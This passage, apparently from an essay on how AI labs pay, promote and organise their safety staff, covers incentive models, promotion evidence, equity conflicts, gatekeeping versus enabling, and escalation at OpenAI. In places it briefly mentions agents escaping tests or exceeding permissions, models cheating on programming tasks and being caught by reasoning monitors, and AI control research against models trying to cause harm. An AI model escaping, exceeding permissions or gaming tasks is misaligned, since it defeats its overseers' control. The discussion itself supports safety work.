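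- *B*₁ is the value to the company of one more unit of effort on shipping, the measured task.
- *B*₂ is the value of one more unit of effort on checking, the unmeasured task.
- *k* is how strongly the tasks compete for the engineer's effort. At 0 they don't compete, and at values near 1 more work on one task makes the other much more of a burden.
- *r* is the engineer's risk aversion, or how much they dislike uncertain pay.
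- *v* is the variance of the random error in the measure of shipping, or how much luck affects it.

The case is simple because it assumes that both tasks become more tiring at one standard rate as the engineer does more of each. The paper's general formula allows the two rates to differ.

The top half of the formula is the company's net gain when the bonus gets the engineer to put one more unit of effort into shipping. The company gains *B*₁ from the extra shipping but loses *k* times *B*₂, because the engineer does *k* fewer units of checking. The bottom half lowers the bonus to allow for luck, since the company has to compensate an engineer who dislikes uncertain pay.

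In the table, a unit of shipping is worth $1 and *k* is 0.5. The middle column sets *rv* to 1, and the last column sets it to 0, as if the company could measure shipping exactly.

| Value of a unit of checking | Best bonus per unit of shipping, with luck | Best bonus, with an exact measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 57 cents | $1 |
| $1 | 29 cents | 50 cents |
| $2 | None | None |

If checking is worth as much as shipping, the best bonus for shipping is about half what it would be if checking were worthless. If checking is worth twice as much as shipping, the best bonus is zero, because each extra unit of shipping brings in $1 but reduces checking by half a unit, which is also worth $1. If a unit of checking is worth $3, the formula gives a bonus of minus 29 cents, so the company would do best to penalize shipping. In practice it would probably just pay a salary.

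A better measure of shipping raises the best bonus from 29 to 50 cents in the second row but makes no difference in the third. A lab with excellent data on launches and none on safety still has good reason not to reward launches much.

The product head and the safety lead may well disagree about *B*₂. If the product head thinks a unit of checking is worth $1 and the safety lead thinks it is worth $2, the product head will want a bonus of 29 cents and the safety lead will want none. The company and the public can disagree in the same way, because the company bears only part of the harm from a flaw. A lab that sets the best bonus for itself may therefore reward shipping more than is best for the public.

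The model also covers tasks that make each other easier. If the safety team builds an automatic test that finds both dangerous flaws and ordinary bugs, checking makes shipping easier and *k* is negative. With *k* at −0.5 and checking worth $1, the best bonus rises to 86 cents. A lab that wants to keep rewarding launches should therefore invest in such tools.

A promotion is one large prize, awarded by people who can use their judgment, whereas the bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model rises steadily with output. They thought the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and the evidence they discuss comes mainly from sales forces and fast-food restaurants. The model's exact figures shouldn't guide promotion policy, but the direction of the effect probably carries over. If launches get people promoted, staff will spend more time on launches and less on work that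 nobody measures.

The model also assumes that people do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. This is realistic for safety staff, many of whom took the job because they worry about AI. The model suggests that a lab with no good measure of safety work should pay a steady salary and choose its hires carefully.

### Why rescuers get promoted

A company can keep promoting the wrong people even when neglecting prevention loses it money. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, oil and semiconductors. Its title comes from an engineer at a car company.

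They found that skipping maintenance or training gives staff more time to produce, so output rises immediately. Breakdowns increase only later, and by then managers may not connect them with the earlier shortcut. The company comes to depend on people who can save a failing project at the last minute, and it promotes them. Once in charge, they tend to favor people like themselves. One project leader told the researchers that his company's culture "rewards the heroes" and that this was how he had got his position.

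The same thing could easily happen at an AI lab. The chief executive will probably meet an engineer who works all weekend to stop an agent that has escaped from a test, but not a colleague who prevented an escape two months earlier by blocking agents' internet access. The lab needs both of them, but its reviewers should ask why the agent escaped and whether the engineer had skipped the same precaution.

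Repenning and Sterman also describe companies where people did get credit for prevention. Du Pont, a chemicals company, spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its equipment ran less of the time. Maintenance costs then fell by an average of 20% in the plants that had adopted a planned maintenance program by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% in 23 comparable plants without the program. Du Pont didn't assign plants to the program at random, so better managers may explain part of the difference.

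At a BP refinery in Ohio, maintenance costs first rose by 30% in six months. The managers persisted, partly because they had played a simulation in which costs rose before they fell. Pump failures dropped from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

Pumps fail often enough that a manager can see prevention reduce the number of failures. A lab can use near misses in the same way. If a safety engineer's new control cuts the number of times agents exceed their permissions from 40 a year to 10, the engineer can present that drop to a promotion committee, provided the monitors still catch such cases.

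Success can also make a prevention team look unnecessary. A member of the Du Pont team predicted that "as soon as you get the problems down, people will be taken away". Company-wide cost cuts later reduced staff and limited the program's growth.

### What staff say about their reviews

Interviews with people who work on responsible AI suggest that reviews often overlook this work or count it against them.

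Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. Eleven of them did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One interviewee said many volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations. Interviewees most commonly said their companies judged them on work that generated revenue.

Some also said that their companies rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not the problem needed one. This puts safety staff at a disadvantage when the best advice is simple. Several people in a later study, for example, recalled an ethical problem where the solution was not to use AI for the feature at all. Such advice might be very valuable, but it gives the person who offered it little to put in a promotion file.

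The later study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), drew on interviews with 25 people. Most were working or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning without that focus. The companies had between about 6,000 and hundreds of thousands of employees.

The researchers concluded that these companies were likely to judge people on a few headline measures, such as revenue or monthly users, and that promotions depended on meeting launch deadlines and improving those measures. One man had been told early on that getting the chief executive to make ethics one of the headline measures "would have just changed everything". Another had interned on a team that wanted to slow down parts of a platform to reduce harm. The team had to prove that the company would lose more money without the change than with it, and he never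 saw anyone do so.

The intern's team also had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues discuss such reorganizations mainly as a threat to working relationships, but a change of manager could also easily make performance reviews less reliable. A new manager can look up a launch date but may have to rely on the employee's account of a problem they prevented before the manager arrived.

Product managers' promotions can also depend on shipping. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in product-related jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. One interviewee, called Jae in the paper, described wanting a promotion but being unable to ship the product that would earn it. "Promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff," Jae said. Jae thought stopping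 people from shipping without telling them how to move forward would be a disaster for the company.

In the survey, 37% of respondents said a lack of incentives made it harder to use generative AI responsibly. But 77% said they or their teams were unclear about what counted as responsible use. A bonus for responsible behavior would do little for people who don't know what the company wants.

Respondents whose companies offered clear incentives were more likely to carry out demanding work such as audits. The link with protecting data privacy and making systems more transparent was weaker and could have been due to chance. Smith and colleagues allowed for differences in company size and industry, but companies that reward audits may also have more money and staff for them, so the survey can't show that the rewards caused the audits.

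These incentives also affect who does safety work. In several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, staff said their coworkers avoided responsible AI work and chose projects with more resources.

Most of these interviewees worked at large technology companies rather than frontier labs. Rakova and colleagues also excluded people who only did research, which rules out many of the alignment researchers at a frontier lab. Those researchers can publish papers and get offers from rivals, which may help them get promoted. David Robinson's complaint that OpenAI's safety staff were too busy sprinting to consider big changes comes first-hand from a lab, but it was about their time rather than their promotions.

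The studies also report what people said about reviews but don't track who got promoted. A lab can compare promotion rates using its own records. If it promotes 6 of its 60 safety staff in a year (10%) and 45 of its 300 product staff (15%), the gap could easily be due to chance. If the same gap lasts for four years, chance is an unlikely explanation, though differences in experience between the groups could still explain it.

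### Changing what counts

A lab can change whom it compares safety staff with, what evidence it accepts and who judges that evidence. It can also change how it reviews the people whose launches safety staff may need to delay. Staff can find a way around any of these changes.

#### A separate career ladder

A career ladder sets out job levels and what an employee must do to reach each one. A ladder for safety staff might require someone seeking a senior post to design an evaluation that other teams rely on, rather than to launch a product.

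The multitask model offers some support for this. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that, where possible, a company should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. It can then offer the first worker strong bonuses without drawing effort away from the other tasks. But they cautioned that some tasks can't be separated. An engineer who builds a payment feature makes many small safety decisions. A separate ladder protects the tester who checks the feature but doesn't change the engineer's incentives.

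It is also hard to write one career ladder for work as varied as engineering and policy analysis. A requirement to publish research, for example, would suit some safety staff but keep others from being promoted. Rismani and Moon found that the standard US and European lists of occupations didn't describe responsible AI jobs well, even though the US list had 923 occupations.

A lab can make its promotion ladder for safety staff look better than it is. If safety staff can rise only to level 6 while engineers can reach level 8, the most ambitious safety staff will leave for product work. The lab should therefore offer both groups the same top level and equal pay at each level. Staff may also relabel product work as safety work if promotion is easier there, so the promotion committee should ask what harm the work was meant to reduce.

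#### Credit for negative findings

Safety staff need credit both for finding problems in a model and for careful tests that find none. A tester who runs four tests a year, each with a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw, has an 81% chance of finding none all year. If reviews count only discoveries, most good testers working at that rate will have nothing to report that year.

Rewarding staff for reporting bad news can also lead them to report it sooner. At one company that Repenning and Sterman studied, the development engineers' motto was "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution". Engineers at another company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress. A lab whose staff behave like that will hear about a dangerous flaw just before launch, if at all.

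It is fairer to judge testers by the quality of their tests than to pay them for each flaw, which would encourage them to report 40 trivial flaws instead of looking for one that matters. To measure that quality, another team could plant 20 known flaws in a copy of the model before an evaluation. A tester who finds 17 of them has done well, even if it turns out that the real model has no flaws. The review should also count false alarms, because a tester who flags everything will find all 20. The other team has to keep changing the kinds of flaws it plants, or testers will learn to look only for the usual ones.

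#### Reviewers who know the field

A specialist can tell a difficult test from an easy one, even when neither finds a problem. A committee of five might include two members from safety teams, at least one of them from outside the candidate's team.

In a small field, though, the specialists are often the candidate's friends and coauthors. They may promote one another so generously that product managers stop respecting the titles. An outside expert would help, but the lab may not want to show confidential work to someone at a university or a rival. It could instead ask the specialists to explain in plain language what the candidate's work changed, and leave the final vote to the whole committee. For example, any engineer can follow and check the explanation "her test showed that our filter missed attacks written in Korean, and the new filter catches them."

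#### Safety goals for product managers

Several people Rakova and colleagues interviewed wanted product teams' targets to include responsible AI. This would help with product teams' incentives, which a separate career ladder for safety staff doesn't change.

The choice of goal matters because people will meet it in the easiest way they can. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 43% of respondents had taken training in responsible AI, but only 14% had attacked a system to find its weaknesses. A goal to "support responsible AI" would probably produce more training certificates. "Fix every serious flaw found in testing before launch" is harder to meet without doing the work. The product manager may still argue about what counts as serious, so the safety team should define that before the tests begin.

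Giving safety a small share of the total score often isn't enough. If launches count for 80% and safety for 20%, a manager who launches on time and ignores safety scores 80. One who delays the launch to fix a flaw might get 70 out of 100 for the launch and full marks for safety, for a total of 76, which is still lower. A minimum standard works better, such as a rule that nobody can get a top rating with a serious flaw left unfixed. But it puts pressure on whoever certifies the fixes, so that person shouldn't report to the product manager.

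A lab can also reduce the need for rewards by requiring the safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe restrictions as a substitute for bonuses when performance is hard to measure. If every launch requires 21 days of testing, a product manager gains nothing by asking for 10. In reviews, the lab should then measure the launch against a date that includes those 21 days.

#### Microsoft's security priority

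Microsoft has tried something similar for computer security across the whole company. Its *Security above all else* (May 2024) announced that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress toward security plans and milestones. The company was responding to a break-in by the hacking group Midnight Blizzard and to recommendations from a US government review board.

That summer Microsoft added security to the "core priorities" in its staff reviews, which take place two or three times a year, according to GeekWire. According to Verdict's *Microsoft links security accountability to employee promotion according to internal memo*, employees who weren't proactive about security could miss promotions and pay rises. But Personnel Today's *Microsoft links security to employee performance reviews* noted that the company hadn't explained exactly how the change would affect pay.

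The memo to staff, quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*, said the security priority was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise". It risks becoming one when every employee has the same goal. If 98% of them meet the goal, it can't much affect who gets promoted.

Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* later reported that every employee had the security priority and that 50,000 had taken part in the company's security academy. Attendance doesn't show whether Microsoft's products became harder to attack.

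An AI lab would find it harder to judge such a goal. A security team can count known holes in its software and the days it takes to close them, but nobody has a list of the ways a new model might deceive its users. The link to senior leaders' pay is probably the part of Microsoft's plan most worth copying, because those leaders control launch dates and budgets. If a fifth of an executive's $10 million bonus depends on safety milestones, missing them costs the executive $2 million. The executive could protect that money by choosing easy milestones, such as publishing a new policy, so the board should set the milestones and have someone outside the company check the results.

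### Equity pay

Frontier labs also pay many employees partly in equity, meaning shares or other rights whose value depends on the company's value. This gives safety staff a personal stake in growth that they may have to slow down.

The size of a safety researcher's financial conflict of interest depends on the decision. A researcher with $2 million of equity in a lab worth $100 billion owns 0.002% of it. If they ask for the 20-day test of the shopping agent, which costs the lab $8 million, their share of the cost is $160. Missing a promotion that would have paid $80,000 a year would cost them far more. But if they call for a long pause in training that would cut the lab's value by a fifth, they stand to lose $400,000 in equity. Managers should worry mainly about promotions in disputes over a launch, and should worry about equity in disputes over pacing.

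A researcher who is willing to lose money on their equity still has to persuade colleagues who may not be. If 2,000 employees each hold $2 million of equity, a proposal that cuts the lab's value by a fifth would cost them $800 million in total. That loss would make the proposal unpopular even if nobody threatened the researcher.

There is still a reasonable case for giving safety staff equity, which rewards them for protecting the company's future as well as for meeting this quarter's goals. In their paper's section on ownership, Holmstrom and Milgrom note that workers who own an asset may even be too cautious with it. A scandal that halves the lab's value would cost the researcher $1 million, which is a good reason to speak up about a flaw. Equity also helps a lab hire people who could earn as much on a capabilities team.

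This argument applies only to harm that reduces the company's value, because equity gives the researcher no financial reason to prevent losses borne only by people outside the company.

Stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, can make matters worse. Suppose a risky launch is equally likely to raise the lab's value by half or cut it by half. A shareholder breaks even on average, but an employee with options to buy $2 million of shares at today's price gains $1 million if the launch succeeds and loses only the chance of a profit if it fails. The launch is therefore worth $500,000 to the employee on average.

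Paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove the conflict, but they could miss out on large gains. If the lab's value triples, a colleague's $2 million of equity becomes $6 million while the cash stays the same. Good researchers might then refuse safety jobs, or feel that the lab considers them less important. A lab could instead let safety staff sell equity on fixed dates. This would limit how much they have at stake at any one time, although they would still want a high price on the next sale date. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public could make such sales easier, but a public price would also let employees see within hours how much money a delay had cost them.

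The strictest rules make the most sense for the few people who can recommend or order a pause, such as the head of safety and the members of a launch review group. The lab could pay them cash equal to the value of their colleagues' equity on the day it is granted, and require them to sell most of the equity they already hold. For a tester on the shopping agent, whose share of the delay's cost is $160, the lab would do better to focus on the promotion committee.

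## Gatekeeping or enabling: how a safety team seeks influence

Safety staff with good pay and a fair chance of promotion still have to get other people to change their plans. They can do this by gatekeeping (setting conditions a project must meet before it goes ahead) or by enabling (helping other teams reach their goals more safely).

At the lab with the shopping agent, a gatekeeping team might receive a finished payment feature on a Monday. One written condition is that the agent refuse at least 98% of the fraudulent payment requests in a standard test. The testers find by Wednesday that it refuses 95%, and they send the feature back on Thursday. On Friday they meet the product head, who thinks half of the failed cases are unrealistic.

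An enabling team would have joined the project months earlier. On Monday its engineers suggest that the agent ask users to confirm any payment over $50. They spend the next two days building fake shops where the product engineers will test the agent every night. On Thursday both teams review the failures together, and on Friday a safety engineer writes a filter for the most common kind rather than a verdict.

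Safety teams often do some gatekeeping and some enabling. In December 2025, Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that his team's role was advisory and that Google's chief executive could overrule its recommendations. Shah thought that asking for a veto wrongly treated the team and the company as adversaries, and he described his job as giving decision-makers the right information. But he also said that before any launch, the lab tests models for present-day harms, such as helping to write suicide notes, and won't launch a model that does badly enough.

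### The case for gatekeeping

With a written condition, a product team knows months ahead what it will have to show. Reviewers who didn't build the feature also have less reason to defend it.

Gatekeeping reaches teams that would never ask for help. Some of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed worked closely with interested product teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones. This is understandable when they have no authority, but it can leave the most careless teams with the least help. One director at a large technology company bristled when the interviewer asked whether he had consulted its fairness team, and said he hadn't needed to. The researchers also contacted product managers they knew at such companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

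Without a required review, everyone may assume that somebody else has checked. Smith and colleagues found that product managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set higher up, rather than as gatekeepers who decide what is ethical. One product manager said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

The main weakness is that reviewers learn of problems late. Ali and colleagues heard that product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, shortly before release. One interviewee thought involving ethics staff much earlier would remove most of the anger. For example, a step asking users to confirm large payments might take an afternoon to add to a design but two weeks to add to a finished product.

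Shah also objects that requiring tests before a launch gives a company a strong incentive to make them quick. For dangerous capabilities, he would rather test at intervals and set the warning threshold well below the level that is dangerous. If a model passed last month, the margin would then be enough to cover its successor. This works only if capabilities change little between tests. Shah expects progress to stay smooth relative to the compute and labor that go into it, but acknowledges that it could become very fast once AI speeds up its own development. He also says that a model's tendency to misbehave can shift a lot between versions, so a lab that relies on good behavior still has to test for it before launch.

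Gatekeeping also gives product teams a reason to avoid review. If a new feature needs a three-week review, a team may call it an experiment or split it into five changes, each too small to require review.

### The case for enabling

Teams that find their safety colleagues useful will tell them about projects early. One woman whom Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product".

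Shah's account of building Gemini, Google's main AI model, shows why practical help matters. The lab has to produce one model that meets perhaps 100 requirements, such as following instructions, responding quickly and speaking many languages. A safety change can unexpectedly make the model worse at something else. Shah says AI companies do care about safety but can make only a few such changes at a time, so outsiders should think of them as apathetic rather than hostile. He recommends telling them exactly what to do and showing why it won't hurt anything else they care about.

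Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, gave 80,000 Hours a similar account in 2025. The people who decide whether to use a safety technique want to know whether it solves a real problem, how it affects performance, what it costs to run and how hard it is to install. Researchers often neglect the side effects. For example, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of 50 million harmless requests a day will annoy users 500,000 times a day. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would reduce that to 5,000 and give the product head much less reason to refuse. Nanda also advises offering finished code, because busy engineers can accept it more easily than build their own.

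He suggests starting with something other teams already want. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch the model cheating on programming tasks, which makes the product better today. Once the monitor is running, adding a check for more dangerous behavior is easier than persuading people to install a new system.

But enabling, like some alignment research, can speed up risky work. In highlights published by the podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, Nanda's test is whether the work advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general. Even work that passes this test can increase the total harm. Suppose the shopping agent handles 100,000 purchases a month in a pilot, and 1% of them are fraudulent. A new filter cuts the rate to 0.1%, so the product team opens the agent to everyone, and it now handles 2 million purchases a month. Monthly frauds have doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, even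 though each purchase is ten times less likely to be fraudulent. The launch may still be right, since many more people benefit, but the safety team should report both the fraud rate and the total number of frauds.

Handing over a tool can also create false confidence. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant or whether they were appropriate.

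The most serious problem may be the social pressure not to object. To object, a safety engineer who has spent six months on a project would have to embarrass colleagues who may by now be friends and who may comment on the engineer's next performance review. Nanda said he can hold a very different view from the people around him, but that it takes active effort. He advised people who find this at least as hard as he does not to join a lab with little interest in safety.

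### How often an objection is right

A reviewer's influence depends partly on how often their objections are right. Suppose a lab makes 200 launches a year, counting small features, and 5% of them, or 10, are unsafe. A reviewer catches all 10 but also objects to 10% of the 190 safe launches, which is 19. About 34% of the 29 objections are right. If the reviewer objects to 40% of the safe launches instead, there are 86 objections and only about 12% are right.

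A product head who has heard 76 false alarms in a year will probably stop listening. Nanda wants his lab's safety staff to call out scaremongering, because otherwise nobody will listen when something really is concerning.

But a low success rate doesn't make the objections a mistake, because a false alarm usually does much less damage than an unsafe launch. Suppose each objection delays a launch by a week, at a cost of $3 million, and prevents the harm if the launch would have been unsafe.

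| | Objects to 10% of safe launches | Objects to 40% of safe launches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objections in a year | 29 | 86 |
| Share that are right | 34% | 12% |
| Net result if an unsafe launch costs $10 million | $13 million gained | $158 million lost |
| Net result if an unsafe launch costs $100 million | $913 million gained | $742 million gained |

At $100 million, any objection with more than a 3% chance of being right is worth the delay, so even a reviewer who is wrong seven times out of eight saves the lab a lot of money.

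The more selective reviewer does better in both cases only because the example assumes that both reviewers catch every unsafe launch. In practice, people who object less also tend to miss more. If the selective reviewer caught only 7 of the 10 unsafe launches, the gain at $100 million per unsafe launch would fall to $622 million, and the lab would be better off with the reviewer who objects more.

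That conclusion can change again if the product head ignores some of the objections. Suppose both reviewers catch everything, but the product head acts on 90% of the selective reviewer's objections and only 40% of the other's. The expected gain is then about $820 million with the selective reviewer and $300 million with the other. In this example, losing the product head's trust costs far more than the unnecessary delays.

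Reviewers can avoid part of this problem by stating probabilities. The reviewer who objects a lot is wrong 88% of the time when they say a launch is unsafe, but could be accurate every time by saying there is a 12% chance that it is. The product head can then decide whether a 12% chance of losing $100 million justifies a week's delay. It is difficult to check how accurate a reviewer's probabilities have been, though, because once engineers have changed a feature, nobody can be sure what the original would have done.

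### What security teams learned

Corporate computer security teams had this problem long before AI labs did. Some earned the nickname "the department of no" because colleagues mostly heard from them when they refused a request. An employee who has to wait three weeks for permission to send a large file to a supplier may use a personal account instead. The security team then can't see where the file went, so the delay has made the company less safe.

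Many security teams responded by offering an approved tool that was just as easy to use, and by adding automatic checks that warn programmers as they write code. They also kept some gates. Since 2004, for example, Microsoft has required a security process for its software, from staff training to a final review before release.

Many of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed saw security and privacy as examples to follow, and often contrasted their formal checks with the informal process for AI ethics. But the researchers point out that security and privacy still rely on individuals inside software teams to champion them, so a required review seems to work best when someone on the product team supports it.

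A good tool can include a gate. A product manager told Smith and colleagues about a system that lists all the data a product uses, along with how and under what terms the company collected it. After approval, a reference number is added to the product's record, where security, compliance or accounting staff can find it. Similarly, OpenAI's monitoring system runs as part of training but can lead staff to pause the training.

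The comparison with security has a limit. A security team can usually offer a safe way to send a file, but a lab may have no safe way to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, in which case somebody has to block the release.

### Ten people on the inside

Enabling may be the only choice for safety staff whose leaders don't support them. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagined a lab in a great hurry whose leaders don't take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, though ten employees do. The ten have no authority, so they have to make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them.

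Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, thought that a thoughtful group of ten people inside an AI company could substantially reduce the risk from that company. He argued that any safeguard they introduce must be inexpensive and very easy to comply with, because the company will remove anything that makes other people's work harder. He therefore favored methods whose complicated parts the group can handle itself. The group could also collect evidence of danger and do alignment research.

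Some commenters on *Ten people on the inside* were less hopeful. One, apparently Shah (others called him Rohin), wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder. He made a partial exception for monitoring the lab's internal AI systems after the fact, which would disrupt only a few people. Shlegeris had pictured the group with 3% of the company's compute, but the commenter estimated about 0.3%. He started from 1%, since ten people might be 1% of the researchers, and lowered it because the company would value their work less than other research. He thought they could still do useful work with that amount.

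Another commenter warned that a company might isolate its teams so that the ten couldn't see what others were doing, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it sees them as troublemakers. Several commenters agreed that ten typical safety researchers would achieve less than a well-chosen group that included people with political skill. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it is better evidence of the obstacles experienced people expect than of what such a group would achieve.

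#### Whether to work inside at all

Shah told Wiblin that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" for making AI systems safe at a technical level. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues that only a competitive frontier company can do some of the things that reduce AI risk. Wiblin notes that Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, since his wife is its president. Critics reply that Anthropic's effort to stay at the frontier encourages a race, which could cancel out much or all of the good its research does. Koehler (2024) wrote in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that 80,000 Hours had become more concerned about such jobs over the previous year. Its overall view was still "it's complicated", because the answer depends on the role and the company.

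The main question is what a lab would do without its safety researchers. If ten of a thousand researchers left the lab that Shlegeris describes, it would probably carry on with weaker safeguards. A lab that attracts staff and customers with its reputation for safety would lose more if they left, so its safety team may be helping it grow as well as making it safer. Researchers can still influence a lab after leaving. When Wiblin asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, Shah named Redwood's work on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it.

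### Choosing between them, and dividing the work

| Condition | Favors gatekeeping | Favors enabling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | The model could help someone kill many people | Users might lose small amounts of money |
| Reversibility | Anyone can download the model and keep it | The lab can restore the old version in an hour |
| Time left | The product is finished and launches in two weeks | The design will stay open for another four months |
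| Backing from the top | The chief executive has upheld refusals before | Executives usually overrule the safety team |

These conditions can favor different approaches, and the choice is hardest when the danger is severe and irreversible but the lab's leaders won't support a refusal. If the safety team announces a launch requirement that nobody will enforce, product teams mostly learn that they can ignore the next one. The safety team may do better to build whatever safeguards it can and take its evidence to someone with the power to stop the launch.

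The survey by Smith and colleagues suggests that support from leaders and company policy matters. Where leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that respondents had adopted a given safety practice were 1.9 to 4.4 times as high. Where the company had a policy on responsible generative AI, the odds that they had attacked their own systems to find weaknesses were about 14 times as high. The difference in likelihood is smaller than the difference in odds. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean that about 42% of people with one did. The survey can't show that the policy caused the testing.

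In a mixed approach, different people do the gatekeeping and the enabling. In a safety team of 12, for example, eight might work alongside product and capabilities staff while four review the riskiest launches. Nobody reviews a project they helped to build. The reviewers publish their conditions while the design is still open, and the other eight help product engineers meet them. Some staff switch roles each year so the reviewers understand the systems and the others don't grow too attached to one project.

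Reviewing fewer launches can also make objections more credible. Suppose the lab can identify 40 launches in advance as high-risk, and 8 of its 10 unsafe launches are among them. If a reviewer looks only at those 40, catches all 8 unsafe ones and objects to 10% of the 32 safe ones, about 70% of the objections will be correct, instead of 34%. The other two unsafe launches will get through unless the automatic tests or the staff working with product teams catch them.

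Under this division, product engineers may stop talking freely to a safety colleague who might report them to the reviewers. The lab should tell the engineers in advance what the colleague will pass on. For example, the colleague might report any failure to meet a written condition but keep quiet about half-finished ideas and ordinary bugs.

### Signs that a team is being bypassed or absorbed

A bypassed safety team hears about projects late or not at all. It can check whether this is happening by comparing the company's list of launches with its own records. If it reviewed 36 of 40 payment features last quarter and only 24 of 40 this quarter, product teams have probably found a way around it. A drop in the notice it gets before a launch, say from 30 days to 6, is another sign. "Experiments" that reach every user are also suspicious.

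Absorption is harder to notice because everyone seems to be getting along. A team may be losing its independence if all its projects began as product team requests, if its members defend the launch date in meetings, or if they loosen a test after the model fails it. A year without a written objection could be another sign, or it could mean the team fixed problems early. The number of designs the team changed helps distinguish the two. A team that raised no objections but got 14 designs changed, two of which caused delays, is probably doing its job.

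The lab can also ask someone from outside the project to test one finished feature each quarter. If the outsider finds a serious flaw, the manager should ask whether the safety engineer on the project knew about it. An engineer who didn't know may need better tests. One who knew and said nothing has probably become too close to the product team, and the manager should find out why it was so hard to object.

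## Escalating a dispute and getting a decision

If a safety engineer objects to a feature and the product head won't change it, either can escalate the dispute by taking it to someone with authority over both. The usual route has five steps. Labs rarely publish how long each step takes, so the times below are targets a lab might set when a launch is a few weeks away.

| Step | Who hears the case | What they can order | Target |
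| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working level | The safety and product staff on the project | Any fix that both sides accept | 2 days |
| Shared manager | The lowest manager above both teams | More tests, a changed feature or a short delay | 3 days |
| Advisory group | Senior safety and technical staff | Usually nothing; they recommend a decision | 7 days |
| Chief executive | The chief executive or a deputy | Anything from a full launch to a cancellation | 2 days |
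| Board committee | A few directors | Reports and, at some labs, a delay | 7 days |

The full escalation process takes 21 days. A safety lead who starts 14 days before a launch gets the chief executive's answer on launch day, so the board committee can only review a product that customers already have. The lab could let urgent cases skip steps, or hold the launch until the appeal is over. But if every appeal held up a launch, safety staff could delay any launch by appealing, so the lab should probably reserve holds for cases of severe or irreversible harm.

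The shared manager may also be hard to reach. If the safety team reports to the head of research and the product team reports to a head of product, the lowest manager above both may be the chief executive, who then has to hear even minor disputes, such as one over a filter setting.

### The bodies at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the third step is the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* described the same division of powers in late 2023.

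OpenAI's reorganization of its Preparedness team may have made it harder to start an escalation. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. Suppose a new model is slightly better at biology and much better at hacking, and the combination would help someone break into a company that makes DNA to order. The biology lead and the cybersecurity lead might each think the other was handling it. Both report to the head of safety, who can assign the case if somebody raises it.

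The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has become more independent of the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was a member when OpenAI set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024), so an appeal against one of his decisions would have gone partly to him. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that he had left by September. OpenAI said then that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

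The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. After OpenAI restructured, Fortune (2025) reported that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, isn't a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. Kolter said the committee would keep its existing powers. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations.

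Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises a US government center that tests frontier models, and will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

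Paul Christiano is likely to take an alarming appeal seriously. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Jordan News also wrote that the committee has final authority over the release of new models. That seems too strong, because the chief executive can approve a launch without the committee's consent. A safety lead who appeals to the committee should therefore ask for a specific order, such as a 10-day delay, before the launch date.

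Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in mid-2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer instead decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. A lab that requires two people to agree also needs a rule for resolving disagreements between them.

### Mira Murati as arbiter

A senior manager whom both sides trust can settle many disputes without a committee. Meyer wrote that Mira Murati frequently had to do this at OpenAI. She reportedly sided with the safety staff on some delays, but not on the launch date of GPT-4o.

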